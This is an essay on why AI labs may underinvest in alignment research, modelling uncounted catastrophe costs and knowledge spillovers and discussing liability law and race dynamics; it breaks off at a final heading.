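# Why AI labs underinvest in alignment: uncounted catastrophe costs and uncaptured safety knowledge

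## Two reasons a lab may spend too little on alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and of finding out when they do not. Much of this work happens at frontier developers, or labs, which train AI systems at or near the highest current capability. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Each lab decides for itself how many researchers and how much computing power to give to alignment rather than to building more capable models or serving customers.

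There are two separate economic reasons to expect labs to spend a smaller share on alignment than would be best for society. If a lab's system caused a catastrophe, the lab would bear only part of the harm. When a lab finds a way to make AI systems safer, it captures only part of the benefit, because other labs can use the finding too. Either reason could hold without the other, though writers on AI policy often treat them as one.

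### Costs to others and benefits to others

Both reasons are externalities. An externality is an effect of a decision on other people that the decision-maker neither pays for nor is paid for, so it gives a profit-seeking firm no reason to change its decision.

Harmful externalities entered economics largely through Arthur Cecil Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of Pigou's examples is a railway whose engines throw sparks into the surrounding woods. The company does not pay for the burnt trees, so it takes less care than it would if it owned the woods. For AI, the catastrophe externality is the part of a catastrophe's expected cost (its probability multiplied by the loss) that falls on others and that the lab causing the risk does not count. Its size depends on how much the lab cares about harm to others and on how much the law would make it pay, which is limited because a company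 cannot pay out more than it owns.

The beneficial kind has its classic treatment in two papers on research. Richard Nelson, in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), asked why a private firm would pay for basic science at all. The results often turn out to be useful far from the firm's own line of business, where it has no way to profit from them. Kenneth Arrow, in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962), looked at information as a commodity and found it an awkward one. It costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy. It is also hard to sell: a buyer cannot judge what it is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to buy. Arrow expected a market economy to spend too little on research partly for this reason. The knowledge spillover, in the case of AI, is the benefit that other labs get, without paying, from safety knowledge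 that one lab produced. (Environmental economists met the same pairing in pollution control, where Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2005), in *A tale of two market failures*, treated spillovers as a further drag on innovation.)

A hypothetical example separates the two reasons. Five labs each run some risk of causing a catastrophe that would cost society $1 trillion. One of them could spend $150 million to develop a training method that would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points at every lab that used it. This would reduce expected losses by $100 million per lab, or $500 million if all five used it, so the research would be worthwhile for society.

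Suppose courts could make each lab pay for every harm its own system causes, so that no catastrophe externality remains. The lab considering the project would decline it, because the project would cost $150 million and save the lab only $100 million in expected damages. The other $400 million in savings would go to rivals that copy the method for free.

Now suppose the lab could charge each rival the full amount the method is worth to that rival, but each lab would bear only 1% of the cost of a catastrophe it caused. The method is then worth $1 million to each of the five labs. The lab that invents it would gain $5 million in all from research that costs $150 million, so it again declines. In this example, neither perfect liability nor a perfect market for methods is enough on its own to get the research done.

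### Knowledge and precautions

Alignment research mostly produces information, such as a training technique, a test that detects a dangerous ability, or a finding that a promising approach fails. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, gives some examples. Researchers have shown that filtering a model's training data can prevent it from learning about biological threats. Others work on interpretability, the attempt to explain what goes on inside a model, though its techniques still need large simplifying assumptions and can mislead. Findings like these are safety knowledge, meaning information that lowers the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe, whichever lab uses it. Any lab that reads how to filter training data, for example, can apply the method to its own models.

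Labs also take precautions. Bengio and colleagues describe releasing models in stages to small groups of users, vetting the people who get access, and delaying a release for more testing. A lab that holds a model back for two months of tests lowers the chance that it does harm, but doesn't make competitors' models any safer.

Unlike safety research, a pure precaution gives rivals nothing to copy. Knowledge spillovers therefore cannot explain why a lab tests too briefly or releases too early, but the catastrophe externality and competitive pressure can. Both the spillovers and the externality lead labs to underinvest in safety research. Counting precautions and research together as "safety", as most budgets and headcounts do, hides this difference.

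In practice, the line between precautions and research is blurred, since running a test is a precaution but designing it is research. A red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) that gets around one lab's safeguards may well have found a method that also works on other labs' models. Safety knowledge, in turn, protects people only once a lab pays to apply it.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) formally separates the effects of safety research from those of delay. In its economic model, a lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers the later hazard, meaning the expected rate of catastrophes. If the lab takes the extra safety compute from capability research, it also delays new capabilities. The delay gives knowledge more time to accumulate before each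 new capability arrives, but it also exposes society to the hazard for longer at each capability level. If the compute comes from customers instead, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before.

Gan finds that safety research using compute taken from customers, and concentrated early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% at full speed to 51%, and from an assumed 25% to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research, so almost all of the gain in those runs comes from knowledge rather than from slowing down. These numbers depend on the calibration, and nobody has measured the true effect of safety research on catastrophe risk.

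### One label for both failures

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, define a public good as something available to all that one party can use without leaving less for others. They argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because companies bear its costs but cannot fully capture its benefits, and because each can free-ride on the others' safety investments. This resembles the knowledge spillover, but they also describe the good as protection against the negative externalities of AI systems, so their argument also covers the catastrophe externality. They say that treating safety as a global public good would mean making "knowledge, measures, and practices" accessible to everyone, which includes both research findings and precautions.

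The economic label is correct, because a lab that spends money on safety gives something away in both cases. But the label obscures the fact that the general public receives the lower risk, while rival labs receive the methods. It also obscures the fact that a lab can keep a method secret but cannot withhold a lower risk of catastrophe from people who have not paid. Unpublished safety knowledge would be a club good in the fourfold table of goods that Blomquist and colleagues use, alongside academic journals, because its owner can withhold it even though sharing would use up none of it.

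The International AI Safety Reports use the other common label, "market failure", with a different emphasis. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) treats competition as the main problem. A frontier model costs a great deal to develop (an estimated $40 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023) but only a few cents per query to run. The leader can therefore take most of the market quickly, which gives developers a strong incentive to skimp on tests if doing so could put them in the lead. The report also names externalities, which it compares to pollution and tobacco, and the time lag between a decision and its consequences as additional factors. It notes an incentive for caution as well, since a company can lose its users' trust through a risky release.

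The 2026 edition makes market failures one of four groups of challenges in managing AI risk. Bengio and colleagues observe that many harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of AI-generated intimate images, and that companies may therefore have too little incentive to invest in research and other efforts to reduce harm. Neither edition's discussion of market failures mentions the other reason for neglecting research, which is that rivals benefit by copying safety methods. A reader who goes from the public-goods paper to these reports could easily think they describe the same problem.

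The evidence for this diagnosis is thin. In the 2025 edition, Bengio writes that "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking" and relies on economic theory and on other industries, such as early airlines that cut corners on safety procedures when margins were narrow. The comparable caution in the 2026 edition is instead about whether the safety measures that labs have adopted work in the long run.

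### What labs spend

Some figures have appeared since then, but none are of good quality. Company accounts are little help. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research and development, other computing, staff and a remainder. Its breakdown has no separate category for safety.

*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column published in Mint in March 2026, estimates how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The labs had declined to give numbers, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety, a little over 3% of the labs' more than 11,000 employees. The count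 includes temporary fellows, people who report bugs for rewards, and staff who work on security or on users' mental health, few of whom do alignment research. It also misses some people because it relies on public information. Anthropic objected that the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the real number and that safety work runs through all its key teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also thought the estimates too low. None of the three gave its own figure.

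Computing power is probably the better measure for a field that uses so much of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted in September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company used its chips. According to *אנתרופיק מציגה*, a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, about 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety between 13 and 20 July. That figure covers one week at one lab and relies on the lab's own classification. Because it counts only research compute, safety's share of all the compute Anthropic uses, including to serve customers, could be a good deal smaller.

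Only the 6% figure is reliable enough to use, because press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Globes reports it as the share of AI-led research compute that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as the share of research compute that AI-led work used, which would not measure safety. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6 to 12% depending on the type of research, which is closer to the Globes reading.

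In 2023, OpenAI promised to put 20% of its computing power into safety research under a new "Superalignment" team. Mint reports that within a year the team had been disbanded and both its leaders had left. The pledge was only an announcement, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI or any other lab spends.

Publications are the weakest measure. In *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and fallen steadily at Anthropic. Commenters soon pointed out that the search had missed a separate site where many of Anthropic's safety posts appear, and that DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which inflates its total. A bigger problem is that labs keep most of their research on language-model capabilities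 private, so outsiders can't tell what share of all their research is about safety. Finke acknowledged at the outset that the link between the count and what it was meant to measure was dubious.

Better data would require companies to keep records for the purpose. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every computing job, with its chip-hours and type, for auditors to check. They devote a supplement to how to distinguish capabilities research from other research, and they think that companies under pressure could game a basic version of the scheme.

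Even if the 6% is right and typical, it does not show that labs spend too little, because there is no agreed figure for what they ought to spend. It also does not show why a lab spends what it does. A lab may have a small safety budget because it ignores most of the harm it might cause, because it takes all of that harm seriously but sees rivals copying its methods, because its leaders think the risk is low, or because it cannot find enough good researchers.

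How labs divide the budget would be more informative than its size. If the spillover were the main problem, labs would neglect research that anyone can use but still test and release their own models carefully. If the catastrophe externality were large, they would spend too little on both. None of the published figures separates the two kinds of spending. Globes describes Anthropic's 6% as compute for safety in general, while Ghaffary describes it as "safety monitoring", which would make it largely a precaution.

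## How the two failures combine: a worked model

Published budgets do not separate the effects of the two failures, so this section uses a small model to illustrate how much each would add to a shortfall in research under stated assumptions, and how one affects the other. Several of the model's inputs are guesses, and its results are not findings from any source.

### Labs, knowledge and losses

Suppose n identical labs each buy x units of safety research at a cost of c per unit. The spillover rate, β, is the share of one lab's research that is useful to each of the others. It ranges from 0, where the research helps only the lab that paid for it, to 1, where it helps every other lab just as much.

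A lab's stock of safety knowledge, K, is its own research plus the useful part of everyone else's. If all labs buy the same amount,

K = x(1 + β(n − 1)).

The multiplier m is 1 + β(n − 1). With five labs and β = 0.5, one unit of research adds one unit of knowledge at the lab that did it and half a unit at each of the four rivals, so m is 3.

A lab's hazard is the expected number of catastrophes its systems cause over the period the model covers. This hazard is h0 for a lab with no safety knowledge and h0·e^(−K) for a lab with knowledge K. Each added unit of knowledge removes about 63% of the remaining hazard, so early research removes far more risk than later research.

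Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same form in a model of labs that choose how fast to develop AI. In the main scenario, a year of safety research with 5% of a lab's compute adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, so one unit is roughly a year's progress at that rate. Gan fitted the rate to an assumed scenario and does not present it as an estimate.

A catastrophe costs society L. The lab's private stake, ℓ, is what the lab itself would lose. The example uses these values:

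- five labs (n = 5) and a spillover rate of one half (β = 0.5)
- a stake of $1 trillion for each lab (ℓ) and a loss to society of $100 trillion (L)
- a hazard of 5% for each lab before any safety research (h0)
- a cost of $5 billion for each unit of research (c)

Only the stake has much evidence behind it. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and ended its first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. OpenAI was reportedly raising money that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Market value is a better guide to the stake than the assets a court could seize, because the owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a law article on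 frontier AI, takes this point from Evans and Gilpatric's work on firms in financial distress.

The true stake could still be much lower than the market value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In the model, a lab that expects to escape blame has a smaller ℓ.

The figure for society's loss, somewhat less than one year of world economic output, may be too low. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which implies a value of $10 million per life. At that value, ten million deaths alone would cost $100 trillion, and human extinction would cost far more.

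The hazard and the cost of research are guesses. Jones finds that spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing the risk could be justified, but only if it is effective enough. Calculating dollar figures in the worked model requires a value for c, but the size of the knowledge gap does not depend on it.

### When a lab loses only from its own accidents

Under own-accident loss, a lab loses its stake only when its own system causes the catastrophe. The lab wants to keep the sum of its research costs and its expected losses, c·x + ℓ·h0·e^(−K), as low as possible. Buying slightly more research raises its costs at the rate c and lowers its expected loss at the rate ℓ·h0·e^(−K). It stops where the two are equal, which is at

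K = ln(ℓ·h0/c),

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, a lab without any safety knowledge has an expected loss of $50 billion, ten times the cost of a unit of research, and so K = ln(10) = 2.30. Rivals' research supplies two-thirds of that knowledge for free. Each lab therefore buys only 0.77 units, for about $3.8 billion.

Society loses L instead of ℓ, and it benefits when any lab becomes safer. One unit of research at one lab adds m units of knowledge across the industry, so society would stop at

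K = ln(L·h0·m/c).

In the example this is ln(3,000), or 8.01. Each lab would have to buy 2.67 units, for about $13.3 billion. Subtracting the labs' choice from society's gives the gap:

gap = ln(L/ℓ) + ln(m).

The first term, the catastrophe externality, is 4.61. The second, the knowledge spillover, is 1.10. Their sum is 5.70 after rounding.

When the labs stop buying safety knowledge, each has a hazard of 0.5%. Another $50 million would buy a lab one more hundredth of a unit of knowledge, which would lower its hazard by 0.005 percentage points. The lab's own expected loss would fall by $50 million, so it would break even. Society's expected loss from that lab would fall by $5 billion, 100 times as much. Half of the new knowledge would also reach each of the four rivals, bringing society's gain to $15 billion. Society therefore gains 300 times what the lab gains, a factor of 100 for the catastrophe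 externality times a factor of 3 for the spillover. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which is why there is one term for each failure.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the same separation in words. One distortion is that some firms have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. Another, which the paper attributes to competition, includes research spillovers. For accidents that hurt third parties, the paper concludes that competition can push care below the efficient level when safety research has a large upfront cost and large spillovers.

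The formula for the gap includes neither h0 nor c, which is fortunate because these are the two inputs we know least about. If research cost twice as much, labs and society would both stop 0.69 units earlier and the gap would stay at 5.70. The gap in dollars, which is $9.5 billion per lab in the example, would double because it grows in proportion to c.

The split between the two failures depends on the ratio of L to ℓ, which the example assumes is 100. If L were ten times larger, the catastrophe term would grow by 2.30. If L were $3 trillion, the two terms would be equal. Even if rivals could use everything a lab learned, m would be 5 and the spillover term would reach only 1.61. The catastrophe term has no upper limit, so a large enough disaster will make the spillover term small by comparison.

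Part of the reason is limited liability, the rule that no court can make a company pay more than it owns. A lab that would lose its whole $1 trillion stake in a $1 trillion accident has nothing more to lose in a $100 trillion one. Its safety research therefore stays at the same level as the potential damage grows, while the amount that would be best for society keeps rising. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* credits the economist Beard with a counterargument. A company that expects to go bankrupt after an accident may spend more on care, because that money would otherwise go to the victims. The effect weakens as accidents become less likely, so it matters little for rare catastrophes.

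For harms that a lab would pay for in full, L equals ℓ and the catastrophe term disappears. If an accident costs $1 trillion and the lab that caused it pays the full amount, the lab still stops at 2.30, while the social optimum is now 3.40. Spillover accounts for the whole gap of 1.10.

Spillovers have a less obvious effect on budgets. The spillover rate β does not appear in the formula for the labs' choice, so under own-accident loss each lab ends with 2.30 units of knowledge whether β is 0 or 0.5. Without spillovers, each lab would have to do all the research itself, at a cost of $11.5 billion. With β = 0.5, it spends $3.8 billion and gets the rest of the knowledge from rivals. A fall in safety budgets after labs began to share more of their findings would therefore not show that labs had become less safe. The loss from spillovers is that labs could acquire much more knowledge at the lower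 cost but have no reason to.

In the model, a pure precaution such as longer testing acts like research with β = 0, so m is 1 and the spillover term is zero. If it lowered a lab's own hazard in the same way as research does, the shortfall in precautions would be 4.61, compared with 5.70 for research.

### When one catastrophe ruins every lab

In the shared-loss case, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. For example, if an AI system escaped human control and wrecked the world economy, shares in every lab would be worthless. Gan's model of racing labs assumes shared loss throughout.

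A lab now has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be safe. Its expected loss is ℓ times the hazard at all n labs added together, and its research lowers each of those hazards. One more unit lowers its own hazard at the rate h0·e^(−K) and each rival's at β times that rate. The total is m·h0·e^(−K), so the lab stops at

K = ln(ℓ·h0·m/c).

In the example this is ln(30), or 3.40, and each lab spends about $5.7 billion. Society's target remains 8.01. Since m now appears in both formulas, it cancels, leaving a gap of ln(L/ℓ), or 4.61.

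The spillover term disappears because the lab now values rivals' safety at the same discount as its own. Under own-accident loss, the lab counted 1% of society's loss from its own accidents and nothing from accidents elsewhere. Under shared loss, it counts 1% of society's loss from an accident at any lab. If research makes five labs safer instead of one, its value to the lab therefore rises in the same proportion as its value to society.

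Rivals still benefit from the research without paying for it, and the lab still ignores their benefit. But this omission is now part of the catastrophe externality instead of the spillover problem, because each lab counts its own $1 trillion stake but not the other four labs' $4 trillion, and L includes those stakes. The omission would remain even at β = 0, when no knowledge leaks, since every lab would still be at risk from the others' accidents.

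The remaining gap of 4.61 has two parts. If the five labs agreed on a single research budget that minimised their combined losses, they would count all $5 trillion of their stakes and stop at K = ln(150) = 5.01. Ignoring each other's stakes therefore accounts for 1.61 of the gap. The other 3.00 comes from the $95 trillion that falls on everyone else, which even perfectly cooperative labs would leave out. Gan also distinguishes what is best for the labs together from what is best for society. The paper's benchmark is the speed that maximises the labs' joint payoff, which Gan notes leaves out consumers' gains and losses beyond the labs' stakes.

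| Who decides, and what they count | Knowledge (K) | Spending per lab | Expected catastrophes, all five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does any research | 0 | $0 | 0.25 |
| Each lab alone, own-accident loss | 2.30 | $3.8 billion | 0.025 |
| Each lab alone, shared loss | 3.40 | $5.7 billion | 0.0083 |
| Labs together, shared loss | 5.01 | $8.4 billion | 0.0017 |
| Society | 8.01 | $13.3 billion | 0.00008 |

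Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same undercounting in a race between two players to deploy a very powerful AI system. Players deploy too early even if they fully count their own loss from ruin, because their combined loss is twice as large. The worked model has five labs, so the corresponding factor is five, and ln(5) is the 1.61 above.

Tan's other main result is that a larger catastrophe does not make either player in that race wait longer, even though they share the loss. A player who waits can still be ruined by the other's system, so the loss from ruin is the same either way and doesn't affect the choice. In the worked model, sharing the loss makes labs do more research, because research is their only choice and it always lowers the risk from rivals. If labs also competed over timing, that could undo the benefit of sharing the loss.

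Most accidents would probably fall between the two cases. A disaster at one lab might lead governments to restrict all labs, reducing the others' value. If an accident elsewhere cost a lab half of its stake, the lab would stop at K = 3.00. The catastrophe term would still be 4.61, and 0.41 of the original 1.10 would remain as a separate spillover term. A lab could also benefit from a rival's accident by gaining the rival's customers. It would then do less research than under own-accident loss, since some of its findings would prevent accidents it would profit from.

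Whether the spillover is a separate failure therefore depends on the kind of catastrophe. It is separate if investigators trace a large cyberattack to one company and only that company pays for it. It is not separate if the disaster would end the whole industry, because labs' fear for their own survival would already have corrected the problem that better rewards for inventors of safety methods would address.

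### Where the two terms stop adding up

The sum ln(L/ℓ) + ln(m) is in units of knowledge. The catastrophe externality accounts for 81% of it and the spillover for 19%, but these percentages do not apply to risk.

Under own-accident loss, the labs' choices leave 0.025 expected catastrophes, and society's choice would leave about 0.00008. If labs started to count the benefit to rivals but still counted only their own stakes, expected catastrophes would fall to 0.0083, which is two-thirds of the whole improvement. If labs already counted all of society's losses from their own accidents, expected catastrophes would already be down to 0.00025, and counting the benefit to rivals as well would add less than 1% of the improvement. The spillover therefore accounts for most of the excess risk if it is removed first, and almost none if it is removed second. Gan runs into the same difficulty when dividing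 the risk of a race between two other causes, and reports the results for both orders along with their average. Anyone who attributes a percentage of the danger to one failure should therefore say which failure they removed first.

The sum also fails when a lab's stake is small. Each formula for K holds only if the first unit of research is worth buying. Under own-accident loss, that unit prevents expected losses at the rate ℓ·h0, so if ℓ·h0 is below c, the lab does no safety research. In the example, this happens when the stake is below $100 billion.

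Ownership of safety knowledge may then not help either. If each lab's stake were $20 billion, the first unit of research would be worth at most $1 billion to the lab that did it and $0.5 billion to each of its four rivals. Even if that lab could charge each rival exactly what the finding was worth to it, its total gain would be at most $3 billion, less than the $5 billion the research would cost. Perfect ownership would therefore create no market for safety knowledge, though society would still want 8.01 units.

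With a stake of $50 billion, the lab still would not do the research for its own use, but the same unit would be worth $7.5 billion to all five labs together. Ownership would then lead to some research, though only 0.41 units of knowledge at each lab. There is no market exactly when ℓ·h0·m is below c, which in the example means a stake below about $33 billion.

The two failures are therefore asymmetric. A lab that would pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to do safety research even if rivals copy everything, whereas a lab that fully owns its findings can sell them only if other labs have enough to lose. Large catastrophe externalities can thus hide the spillover, because labs that don't want safety knowledge won't complain that others copy it.

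A $20 billion stake can be realistic even for a leading lab worth more than $1 trillion, because the lab's decisions depend on the loss its leaders expect and the risk as they see it. If they thought a catastrophe had only a 2% chance of costing the company its value, a $1 trillion stake would affect their decisions as a $20 billion stake would. If they expected to lose everything but put the hazard without safety research at 0.4% instead of 5%, ℓ·h0 would be $4 billion and again they would buy nothing. Real labs do pay for some safety research, perhaps because their expected losses are above the threshold, or for reasons the model omits, such as making products more reliable, satisfying regulators or acting on their employees' convictions.

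### What the model leaves out

The formulas add hazards as if they were probabilities, which is accurate only when the hazards are small. Five labs with a hazard of 5% each have a combined hazard of 25%, but the probability of at least one catastrophe is 22%, since more than one could happen. The error is negligible once labs have done some research, but it matters for people who think the danger is very high. Gan's main scenario, for example, has a catastrophe probability of 75%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Under shared loss at that level of danger, a lab's stake would probably be lost whatever the lab did, so it would have less reason to pay for safety than the formula implies.

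Real labs also differ in the size of their stakes. Suppose four labs have stakes of $1 trillion and a fifth has a stake of $250 billion. Under own-accident loss, the fifth lab wants only 0.92 units of knowledge, and 1.84 units reach it from the other four. It takes its own losses into account but does no research, because it already receives twice the knowledge it would have paid for. An outsider who saw its empty safety budget might wrongly conclude that it ignored catastrophe. Adding more labs also changes the results, and it affects the two failures differently.

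The worked model assumes a constant cost per unit of safety knowledge, which is probably too optimistic. In Gan's model, quadrupling the share of compute that goes to safety makes a lab learn only 1.5 times as fast. At the ordinary pace in that model, society's 8.01 units would take almost eight years. The worked model does not include time, so labs could buy the same knowledge at once for $13.3 billion each. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP every year, or roughly $300 billion for the United States alone, is justified in most of the scenarios considered. The sums in the worked model are small because it assumes that money buys safety quickly, so they should not be used as budget targets.

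In the model, knowledge is the only way to reduce risk, and every lab applies what it knows at no cost. If a method made products slower or more expensive, a lab with a small stake might leave even free knowledge unused. Real labs can also take precautions, and one that spends little on research might take more of them instead.

The model's largest omission is speed. Its labs do not compete to arrive first, and they never lose a customer by helping a rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models speed but leaves out safety research. In their model, safety advances at a fixed rate that no firm can influence, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm has run ahead of it. Each firm chooses only when to race and when to pause, so neither failure to fund research can arise. Gan also holds safety effort fixed while labs choose their speed. In these models,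 a lab can have the right safety budget and still be dangerous because it moves too fast.

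## The view that uncounted catastrophe costs are the main failure

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil calls the catastrophe externality "the core market failure" in AI. Weil also mentions a public-goods problem in safety research and arms-race dynamics among labs, but would leave those to "adjunct policies" such as prizes, subsidies and international coordination.

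One argument for this ranking is that the externality affects so many of a lab's decisions. A lab that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would have a reason to test longer, release later and look for new safety methods. Weil argues that regulators can order labs to adopt a known practice but are poorly placed to make anyone discover a new one. The other argument is that only the catastrophe term in the worked model can grow without limit.

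The Future of Life Institute (2026), which is campaigning for a model liability bill, writes that frontier AI faces "almost none of the accountability we demand of far less dangerous activities."

### How much of a catastrophe a lab would pay for

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis of people who cannot pay for the harm they do. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment exactly like a possible $30,000 one, and a company behaves the same way. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build a plant that is not worth the risk, and then spend too little on safety. Shavell proves that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care, and that above this point care rises with assets. The worked model has a similar threshold,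 below which a lab buys no safety research.

Weil applies this to AI in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a law review article. Under assumptions Weil considers plausible, most of the expected harm comes from disasters after which nobody could collect damages. Human extinction would leave no one to sue. Much smaller catastrophes could leave the courts working but still cost more than the company and its insurers could pay. Making other defendants share liability wouldn't help much. Weil estimates that it would raise the largest payable claim less than tenfold, and in the worked model even a tenfold larger stake would reduce the catastrophe term of 4.61 by only 2.30.

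However, today's leading labs are far richer than Shavell's utility. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public. The table below compares losses of several sizes with that value and with a hypothetical developer worth $10 billion. It counts each death as a loss of $10 million, the value that Jones's figures imply, and ignores all other damage. It also assumes that a developer would pay for an accident up to its full market value.

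| Deaths | Loss to society | Share counted by a $1.5 trillion lab | Share counted by a $10 billion developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $20 billion | 100% | 50% |
| 100,000 | $1 trillion | 100% | 1% |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | $100 trillion | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| 8 billion | $80,000 trillion | 0.002% | 0.00001% |

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurers could feasibly cover all or most of the $20 billion loss in the top row. Limited liability makes no difference to a lab worth $1.5 trillion when the loss is that size. It starts to matter for such a lab only when an accident costs more than almost any industrial disaster in history. Someone who expects AI accidents to cost less than a trillion dollars therefore has little reason to worry about limited liability at the largest labs, but plenty of reason to worry about it at small ones.

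The table overstates what labs would expect to pay because it is calculated as if victims always won in court. Under current American law, Weil explains, victims would usually have to prove negligence, which means naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Courts do not accept "don't build the system" as such a precaution. If victims could prove negligence in only one case out of ten, a lab would expect to pay a tenth of even a $20 billion loss. The alternative is strict liability, under which the injurer pays however careful it was. As Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, this rule already applies to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger.

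Shavell found that a negligence rule has an advantage when injurers can't pay for all the harm they cause. A company that takes the care a court requires owes nothing, so the final step up to that standard removes its entire liability. It may take that step even if it could pay for only part of the harm. In the worked model, a lab choosing precautions with no spillovers would take full care under a negligence rule if its stake was at least 37% of the loss (1/e, regardless of the hazard or the cost of care). A $1.5 trillion lab would then take full care against accidents of up to about $4.1 trillion.

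This only works if judges know what full care is. Weil expects them to require only well-established safety practices. Negligence law could then lead a lab to test its models properly but give it no reason to invent better tests.

Someone can agree with Weil about the problem and still doubt that lawsuits are the solution. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, considers liability after the event inadequate on its own and in some respects "perverse", and wants government or neutral experts to check labs' work beforehand.

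### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

Limited liability concerns losses that a lab does not bear, but in Tan's model of a race, even a loss that both players bear does not slow them down. The paper, revised in May 2026, describes two "sovereign agents" racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. Tan has the United States and China in mind, but the argument would also apply to two labs.

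The player who deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the system does what its maker intends and creates a prize worth V, of which the other player gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, and each player loses D no matter who deployed. The expected payoffs are:

- going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- going second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers to go first when the top line is larger than the bottom one. Both contain the expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is (1 − 2S)πV > I, or

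V > I/((1 − 2S)π).

The size of the catastrophe is no longer in the formula. A player without a rival would compare going first with doing nothing, which is worth zero, and would deploy only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where players rush to deploy a system even though they expect to lose by doing so.

Suppose, for illustration, that deployment costs $100 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, the winner takes the whole prize, and a catastrophe would cost each player $10 trillion. If the prize is worth $500 billion, a player who goes first expects to lose $650 billion and one who goes second expects to lose $1 trillion. Both try to go first because the expected loss is smaller. The next table gives the smallest prize that would lead to deployment, for this catastrophe and for one ten times worse.

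| Who decides | Each player would lose $10 trillion | Each player would lose $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| A player racing a rival | $0.11 trillion | $0.11 trillion |
| A player with no rival | $1.22 trillion | $11.2 trillion |
| A planner who counts both players' losses | $2.33 trillion | $22.3 trillion |

A penalty that falls only on the player whose system fails does not cancel out. If that player must pay P and the winner still takes everything, the racing threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)P)/π. In the example, a penalty of $1 trillion doubles the threshold to $0.22 trillion. The penalty would have to be twice D, or $20 trillion, to reach the planner's threshold. Tan admits that nobody could post that much money in advance, but says any smaller penalty would still help.

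In a race, then, caring more about catastrophe helps only if the loss falls more heavily on whoever caused it. Caring more can even make things worse. If a player thinks its system is safer than its rival's, deploying first seems to protect everyone, and the larger the possible catastrophe, the stronger the reason to go first. In the example, a player who believed its system was one percentage point safer would see $100 billion in expected benefit from deploying before its rival, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". That would cover the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy for any prize, however small.

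The cancellation assumes that a player who holds back gets the payoff for going second. This is a strong assumption because it treats the rival as certain to deploy at once with a system just as likely to fail. Tan's model allows systems to become safer over time, but it derives the racing threshold by comparing the two roles at a single moment. If holding back led the rival to hold back too, both would gain time for safety work, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

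Tan's results also support the view that the rewards for coming first, rather than uncounted losses, are the main problem. In Tan's example, promising the second player 47.6% of the prize raises the racing threshold as much as a $20 trillion penalty would. Tan calls the winner-takes-all prize the primary incentive to deploy early. For real companies, the prize may be split more evenly than the model assumes, since investors currently value both Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. The paper is good evidence that a shared loss can fail to deter racing, but weaker evidence that uncounted losses are the main cause of it.

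### Reasons for a lab to hold back anyway

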